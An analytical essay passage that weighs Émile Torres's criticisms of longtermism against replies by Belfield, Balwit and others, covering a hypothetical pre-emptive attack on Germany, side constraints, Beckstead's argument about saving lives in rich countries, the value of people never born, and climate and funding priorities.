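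In an example from Torres, Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years, while Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born at that time. If only total wellbeing matters, and the two totals are equal, then anyone willing to torture Joey to stop the bomb must also be willing to torture Suzy. Many people would torture Joey, at least hypothetically, but would be appalled by torturing Suzy. A consequentialist who gives no weight to merely possible people can treat the two cases differently. So Belfield is right that all consequentialists face some version of the objection, but the version about Germany is especially difficult for those who count future lives as Bostrom does.

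The high stakes also make the old objection worse by allowing weaker evidence to justify an attack. A president who counts only living people needs about a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe to justify the attack. Believing in such a chance should require fairly strong evidence, which other people can examine. Almost any rumour might justify believing in a one-in-a-million chance, and with 10^45 future people at stake, hardly any suspicion is too weak to act on. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of Häggström's book, makes the related complaint that one can invent any number of scenarios like the lunatic in Germany, which can't all be grounds for bombing somebody.

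Belfield also mentions the reply that other ethical views would require the same action. This is plausible if the lunatic is certain to succeed, because the Germans will then die whatever the president does, and many people who reject consequentialism would allow the attack to save everyone else. But in the version Torres uses, the odds are one in a million, so without the attack the Germans and everyone else would almost certainly have lived. Few other views would require the president to kill 83 million people in these circumstances.

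Finally, Belfield finds the accusation odd because longtermists give such high priority to peace, disarmament and avoiding catastrophes. They do, and this makes them unlikely to promote war, but the president in the example also wants to avoid a catastrophe.

### Side constraints

Belfield's remaining point is that longtermism need not be utilitarian, which he says takes away "some" of the objection's force. But Ord's other reasons for protecting humanity, such as a debt to past generations, do not themselves forbid killing anyone, so a longtermist who wants to rule out the attack also needs a side constraint against killing.

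Häggström accepts absolute limits on what may be done. He finds no flaw in Bostrom's reasoning in the abstract, but says "there are things that you simply cannot do", however much future value is at stake. Debunking Denialism describes him as keeping expected utility as a teaching device while refusing to bomb Germany. He remains a supporter of longtermism, and Balwit reports that he resents how Torres uses the passage. His position is good evidence for Belfield because it shows that a longtermist can hold that some acts are absolutely forbidden, though, as Torres replies, not everyone would follow him.

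Other longtermists take a similar view, though less absolutely. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers against acting without integrity. He recognises that people feel licensed to do whatever it takes when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act, but tells them never to give in to this temptation, partly because one unscrupulous person could discredit the whole cause. MacAskill goes a little further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), writing that naive calculations in favour of harming people for the greater good are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would produce the best outcome.

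Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism is more awkward for Belfield. They argue that when the stakes are high enough, people ought to choose something close to the best option for the world, even if they would ordinarily be free to favour their own interests. They limit the argument to choices in which no serious side constraint applies, such as how to spend a charitable budget, so it does not justify bombing Germany. But they set constraints aside instead of defending them. Many philosophers who believe in side constraints think that high enough stakes override them, and a longtermist who agrees still has to explain why 100 million expected lives are not enough.

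One possible explanation is based on what each person stands to lose. If the president attacks, every German dies. If the president does nothing, no living person faces more than a one-in-a-million risk from the lunatic, and future people who might never exist have no complaint. A longtermist can accept this reasoning, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that creating happy people is as valuable as saving them.

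### Permission and misuse

Torres makes two claims about killing and sometimes conflates them. The first is that longtermism, consistently applied, would permit an atrocity in some circumstances. The second is that people who believe in longtermism might commit an atrocity, whether or not the theory permits it. Belfield mostly answers the first claim. But the minibook's warning about politicians and lone actors is at least as much about the second. So is Torres's remark in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* that people who believe the stakes are so high may use "extraordinary means" against anyone in their way. In the futures magazine Farsight, Torres again spoke of "true believers" who could use the ideology to justify violence.

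Häggström's example is also mainly about misuse. He was uneasy about politicians using Bostrom's conclusion as a guide to policy, and asked whether world leaders could be trusted to understand the side effects of an attack. A president who forgets to include the risk of a wider war gets the wrong answer by a margin of 17 million lives. So although the calculation can be used to defend the theory, it gives little reassurance about the people who might apply it.

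Balwit addresses misuse more directly than Belfield. She doesn't think an autocrat's use of the future as a pretext counts strongly against longtermism, because the autocrat could have cited some other ideal. She is less sure about sincere believers, and calls it an open question whether longtermism is more susceptible to atrocities than other ideologies. She points out that longtermists have published warnings against fanaticism and against taking expected value too literally, including one by Bostrom, and that many are vegetarians who donate to charity. This is reassuring about the longtermists of 2021, but less so about a future politician who has adopted the idea that nothing matters as much as humanity's survival without reading the literature on its limits.

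Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is closer to real policy than the German case. He argued that a powerful country might, as a last resort, have to act alone and pre-emptively against another state, even violating its sovereignty, to stop a technology that threatened everyone. Torres describes this as endorsing violence to ensure a posthuman civilisation. That is a harsh summary of a passage about last resorts, and many people with no interest in posthumans would agree with Bostrom if the danger were clear. But it is hard to decide when the danger is clear enough, and a leader will think he needs less proof if he believes more lives are at stake.

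How worried one should be depends partly on how much power longtermists have. Torres wrote in the Aeon essay that their influence was difficult to overstate. An employee of the Future of Humanity Institute replied in *Remarks about longtermism* that overstating it is easy, since one could claim that the leaders of the major economies are all devoted to longtermism. But one longtermist leader with nuclear weapons would be enough to carry out a mass killing. The philosopher Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, shares some of the concern. In a passage that Torres quotes, he warns that longtermism can supply "a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve humanity's odds of survival.

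The commenter who had brought up Hiroshima under *Is existential risk a useless category?* suggested two partial remedies: effective altruists should include important caveats whenever they promote the view that only consequences matter, and somebody should correct naive calculations about high-stakes cases whenever they appear. The commenter thought Torres was already making such corrections.

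## Whether longtermism neglects people alive now, above all the poor

Torres's last charge is that longtermism directs help away from those who need it most, which bears on every donor's decision about whom to help. The minibook bases this charge on a passage in Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation.

### Beckstead's passage

Beckstead (2013) argued in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that what matters most for the world as a whole is how our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Ordinary good deeds can affect this. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child may earn more later, the parents have more time, and the school has more money for other pupils. They all go on to affect other people. Beckstead calls these consequences ripple effects and thinks they may eventually outweigh the benefit to the child.

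He then applies the idea to saving lives. He finds it plausible that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. His argument needs five premises:

1. What matters most about saving a life is its effect on the far future.
2. A person who survives affects the far future through ripple effects, for example by working and inventing things.
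3. These effects are larger in rich countries, which have more innovation and more productive workers.
4. Faster economic and technological development is good for the far future.
5. Saving either life costs the same and does the same immediate good.

Beckstead says he has no great confidence in his main thesis, and that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach or whether they are good. He also sets aside questions of justice and special obligation, so the passage is about which outcome is better and doesn't settle whom anyone ought to save.

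The weakest premise is that faster development helps. Beckstead gives a rough example in which moving through a dangerous century one year faster lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. Since he expects humanity to last at least ten billion years, this adds 100 years to its expected future. But he admits that someone else could make a similar calculation in which faster development shortens humanity's expected future by 100 years. If that person is right, the argument favours saving the life in the poor country instead.

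Belfield could have pointed out that his own policy of slowing down dangerous technologies assumes that more innovation is not always better. He could have added that rich countries develop most of those technologies.

### The charge of white supremacy

The minibook uses "white supremacy" in a scholarly sense, to mean a system in which whites overwhelmingly control power and resources, regardless of anyone's intentions, rather than in the everyday sense of a belief that white people are superior and ought to dominate others. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* credits the scholarly sense to Frances Lee Ansley, a legal scholar. Torres argues that if donors followed Beckstead's reasoning, they would move help from poor countries to rich ones and so strengthen that system.

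This is a claim about effects, so evidence of good motives doesn't refute it. Balwit points out in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on about $20,000 a year as a student. Torres replied, fairly, that the criticism was aimed at an idea and that people can behave better than their theories recommend. But in the same text Torres suggests that longtermism attracts wealthy white people because it gives them another reason not to care about suffering in the Global South. That is a claim about motives, and the only evidence Torres offers is the movement's demographic make-up.

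The scholarly sense of "white supremacist" raises its own problem. In a comment on *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, Alex HT asked why a rich country's health service would not count as white supremacist too, since it spends money on its own citizens that could help poorer people elsewhere. Torres could answer that it does count, because scholars who use the term this way often apply it to ordinary institutions. But then the charge applies to nearly every government in Europe and North America, and longtermism is no longer a special case.

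Belfield answers that longtermists are not committed to giving money to rich people. They may pay scientists in rich countries, but so does anyone who funds malaria vaccine research, and in both cases the money is meant to help others. He adds that most longtermists started out working against extreme poverty or factory farming and feel torn about choosing between causes. He also finds the accusation ironic because he thinks future people are our moral equals, and that when a person is born matters no more than their race, yet they have no vote or voice while people alive today impose burdens on them.

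The vaccine comparison is a good defence of paying scientists, but it doesn't help with Beckstead's passage, which is about whose life to save and which Belfield never discusses. Equality between generations doesn't settle how to choose between a rich and a poor person who are both alive now. Beckstead also counts everyone equally, and he reaches his conclusion because future people vastly outnumber the two whose lives are at stake.

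jtm quoted the passage in full under Belfield's post and called it very objectionable. jtm thought that an argument with such a troubling conclusion needs strong evidence, and that Beckstead should have warned readers to be wary of reasons for favouring people like themselves. Another commenter recalled a 1991 memo in which Larry Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, argued for moving pollution to poor countries because this was economically efficient. This commenter would have dropped the objection if Beckstead had added in brackets that it is usually far cheaper to save lives in poor countries.

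Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh defended the passage as an abstract argument about very long periods of time. He suggested that in the twelfth century the same reasoning would have favoured saving someone in what is now Turkey over someone in war-torn Britain, because the Muslim world was far ahead in science and engineering. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the argument is about race. He found nothing in the longtermist literature that built on the passage. He also doubted its conclusion, since inequality may make societies less stable, and thought one could reasonably call the passage thoughtless.

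Belfield understated the point's place in Beckstead's thesis, however, by describing it as one paragraph on one page. Beckstead returns to it some sixty pages later to illustrate how his conclusions might change ordinary priorities. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, in turn, overstates the point's influence. Torres says that Hilary Greaves has explicitly endorsed the same view, but in the quotation Greaves says only that something else may do even more good than transferring money to the global poor, not that the lives of rich people are more important to save.

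Dylan Balfour, who otherwise admired the thesis, thought the scholarly label could arguably apply to the passage, but stressed that this implied nothing about Beckstead's motives. He also thought that longtermism itself doesn't imply the passage's claim, which depends on particular commitments such as total utilitarianism.

A distinction that Greaves and Tarsney draw in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* supports Belfield. They argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism. On the expansive version, there are many ways of improving the far future, and these determine the value of our options in nearly every choice. Beckstead's passage needs something like the expansive version, because it applies longtermism to an everyday decision about whose life to save. Greaves and Tarsney don't decide which version is more plausible. A longtermist who accepts only the minimal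 one can fund work against pandemics and still use ordinary ethics to decide whose life to save.

### Other things being equal

Balwit and several commenters rely on the fact that other things are not equal. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that its best ones save a life for roughly $5,000. In rich countries, most of the cheap ways to save lives have already been used. The British health service will usually pay around £30,000 for an extra year of healthy life, which is about $1.2 million for a patient who gains 30 years. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million.

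| Price of saving a life in a rich country | How many times as much good it must do to beat $5,000 in a poor country |
|---|---|
| $500,000 (an unusually good bargain) | 100 |
| $1.2 million | 240 |
| $13 million | 2,600 |

The total good in the right-hand column includes all later effects. At market prices, an average American produces about a hundred times as much as an average person in the poorest countries, and less after adjusting for lower prices there. So if later effects were proportional to output, spending in the poor country would do more good at the British or American price and about as much at the bargain price. The gap in scientific invention is larger than the gap in output, so someone could still defend the opposite result, but only with evidence that Beckstead doesn't provide.

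Sometimes, though, other things are nearly equal. In 2021, governments and manufacturers had to decide which countries would get scarce COVID-19 vaccine doses first. If a dose would have saved as many lives in Malawi as in Germany, Beckstead's argument would have favoured Germany. The difference in cost makes the passage harmless for donors choosing between charities, but not for those allocating vaccine.

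Torres objects that a theory has already gone wrong if it favours the rich in principle, even when practical considerations favour the poor. This is too strong as a general rule against favouring useful people. Most people would accept vaccinating nurses first in an epidemic because nurses will save others. But nurses are useful to the people who have to wait, while the benefits of saving a rich person may never reach the poor person who dies. Torres also points out that poor countries are less productive partly because of colonialism and exploitation. The argument for favouring the rich would then count the results of an injustice as a reason to give its victims less, and a theory that ignores this is at best incomplete. Beckstead sets justice aside, which makes his claim easier to defend but less useful to anyone who has to choose whom to save.

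### People who are never born

Torres agrees with Belfield about equality between generations. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* tells readers to care equally about people "no matter when they exist" and to make sacrifices for people who will live centuries from now. But Torres denies that it is a loss if someone never exists.

This is why Torres would treat Joey's delayed bomb differently from Suzy's birth-preventing technology. The bomb has a million victims, although none of them is alive yet, while the technology has no victims. Torres makes the same point with a trolley heading down an empty track. If it continues, five people will never be born, and if a bystander diverts it, it will kill one person. Anyone who values creating a happy life as much as saving one seems to have a reason to divert it, but almost everybody would find that monstrous.

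Belfield's comparison with racism works only for victims like Joey's. The present generation can exploit people who will exist, by leaving them a ruined climate or buried nuclear waste, but not people who will never exist. So Torres can accept everything Belfield says about voiceless future generations and still reject the claim that extinction would be a tragedy for the trillions who would otherwise have lived.

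The main difficulty for Torres is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a government can either burn cheap coal for a century or pay for clean energy. The choice affects which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, so after two hundred years perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If the government chooses coal, people then will have lives that are hard but worth living. The policy hasn't made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. If something can be bad only when it is bad for somebody, it is hard to see what was wrong with burning the coal.

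This is awkward for Torres, who wants the harm that climate change does to people in the distant future to count. Torres could say that when the same number of people will live either way, it is better if those who live are better off, whoever they are. The coal policy would then be wrong, without any implication that a larger population is better. But Torres would have to give up the simple argument, which they use against Balwit, that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for a particular person. Torres says they are well aware of the problems with such views, but doesn't discuss them there.

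Beckstead considers a compromise that gives some weight to "extra" people, but less than to others. He objects that a high weight is hardly different from counting them fully, while a low weight has the same problems as ignoring them. The earlier figure of 10^14 future people makes this worse, because each would have to count for less than 1/12,500 of a living person before the 8 billion now alive outweighed them.

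Someone who sees no value in adding happy people can still care a great deal about the far future. Andreas Mogensen, in *What does the future ask of us?*, discusses the view that adding a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse, while adding a miserable life makes it worse. He thinks that even on this view, with a further assumption, one can argue that the long-run future is overwhelmingly important. But someone who holds it would have more reason to prevent future misery than to make sure humanity survives.

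Torres developed their position on extinction in *Human Extinction* (Routledge, July 2023). That month Andrew Anthony profiled Torres in *The Observer* under a headline that included the question "What if everybody decided not to have children?" Torres (2025) writes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that there would be nothing bad about this, so long as everyone chose freely. Torres holds what they call an equivalence view, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On the rival "further-loss" views, the absence of humanity afterwards is bad as well. Torres also distinguishes pro-extinctionist views, on which it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

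The difference between the first two views can change what a donor should do. Suppose one programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people by two percentage points, and another lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On Torres's view the first is better, because it saves about 158 million lives in expectation, while the second saves 80 million. A longtermist who expects the survivors of the first catastrophe to repopulate the world would choose the second programme, because it also preserves a trillion future lives in expectation.

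Since then Torres has written more about attempts to replace or transform humanity. The Nation's author page *Émile Torres* lists a July 2026 article on the push to digitize the whole world, including human beings.

### Climate change and "mere ripples"

If extinction is bad only because people suffer and die, then a climate disaster that kills millions is bad for the same reason, whether or not humanity recovers. *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* accuses longtermists of overlooking this. It opens with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk and who said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. Torres traces the attitude to Bostrom, who counted the world wars and the Black Death among "mere ripples". Bostrom also expected other influences on economic growth to far outweigh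 the damage from global warming, since world output had grown by some 3,700 per cent in the twentieth century. Growth in world output does little to help the 18 million people in Bangladesh whom rising seas may displace.

Alex HT answered the "mere ripples" charge by saying that a smaller thing can still be important. That is true, and Bostrom did call the events he was describing tragic for the people affected. But a donor with a limited budget has to rank problems and may never fund the lower-ranked ones.

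Ord's estimates show how low a priority ordinary climate damage can become. He gives climate change and nuclear war each a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, compared with 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the climate figure would mean 8 million expected deaths among people now alive. That is similar to the 5 million deaths implied by the World Health Organization's estimate that climate change will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. But if 10^14 future lives are also at stake, the expected loss from a climate-driven existential catastrophe rises to 100 billion lives, and the 5 million deaths barely change the total.

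Balwit replies that whether longtermists care about climate change is a separate question from whether it is an existential risk. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, she says that nearly all of them want society to spend much more on it. She says they put most of their own money into other causes because climate change is less neglected. It already received $5–9 billion a year from philanthropists and hundreds of billions from governments and companies, while nuclear security had no major funders. Torres protests that they never accused longtermists of not caring at all. Torres's complaint is about a framework that makes existential risk the top priority and then doesn't count most climate damage as part of that risk.

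Balwit's argument works well for a small group of donors deciding where to send their next dollar. It weakens as other causes receive more money, and it doesn't address the stronger claims in the literature. Torres quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying "short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers". If so, the deaths this century should have almost no influence on the decision, even if nobody else were working on climate change.

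Belfield says only that there are many huge tragedies and that people must choose where to spend limited time and resources. But he would give higher priority than Ord does to climate change, nuclear weapons and the collapse of civilisation, which would move more money towards problems that also threaten people alive now. If he ranks them higher because he thinks they are more likely to destroy humanity's future, however, Torres's objection remains. Torres thinks the deaths of millions are reason enough to prioritise these problems, and returned to the subject in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022).

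### How the money divides

In 2021 Balwit estimated that about $200 million a year was spent on longtermist causes. GiveWell raised more than $500 million that year, mostly for health programmes in poor countries. On these figures, donors connected with effective altruism had not abandoned the poor. But Torres was worried about the trend, and the figures don't show how the money is divided today, because they predate much of the recent growth in concern about AI. Nor do they refute the charge against longtermism itself, because much of GiveWell's money comes from people who aren't longtermists.

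A better test is what the $200 million could have done for people alive now. The table uses the costs per life given earlier and assumes that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Use of $200 million | Expected lives saved among people now alive |
|---|---|
| Malaria charities, at $5,000 per life | 40,000 |
| AI safety, on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate | 16,000 |
| Arms control, on the lowest estimate derived from Belfield and jtm | about 500,000 |

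If Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is right, choosing AI safety over malaria means losing 24,000 lives a year among people now alive, which only the value of future lives could justify. If the estimate for arms control is right, longtermist spending does more than the malaria charities for people alive now, including the poor, who would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. But both of these estimates are of expected lives and rest on guesses about how far money reduces risk, while the estimates for malaria nets rest on randomised trials.

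The philosopher Alice Crary makes a different complaint in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She argues that effective altruism as a whole is uncritical of existing political and economic institutions, and that it diverts money from movements for social change. Moving money from AI safety to malaria nets would not satisfy her, because nets save lives without changing the institutions that help keep people poor.
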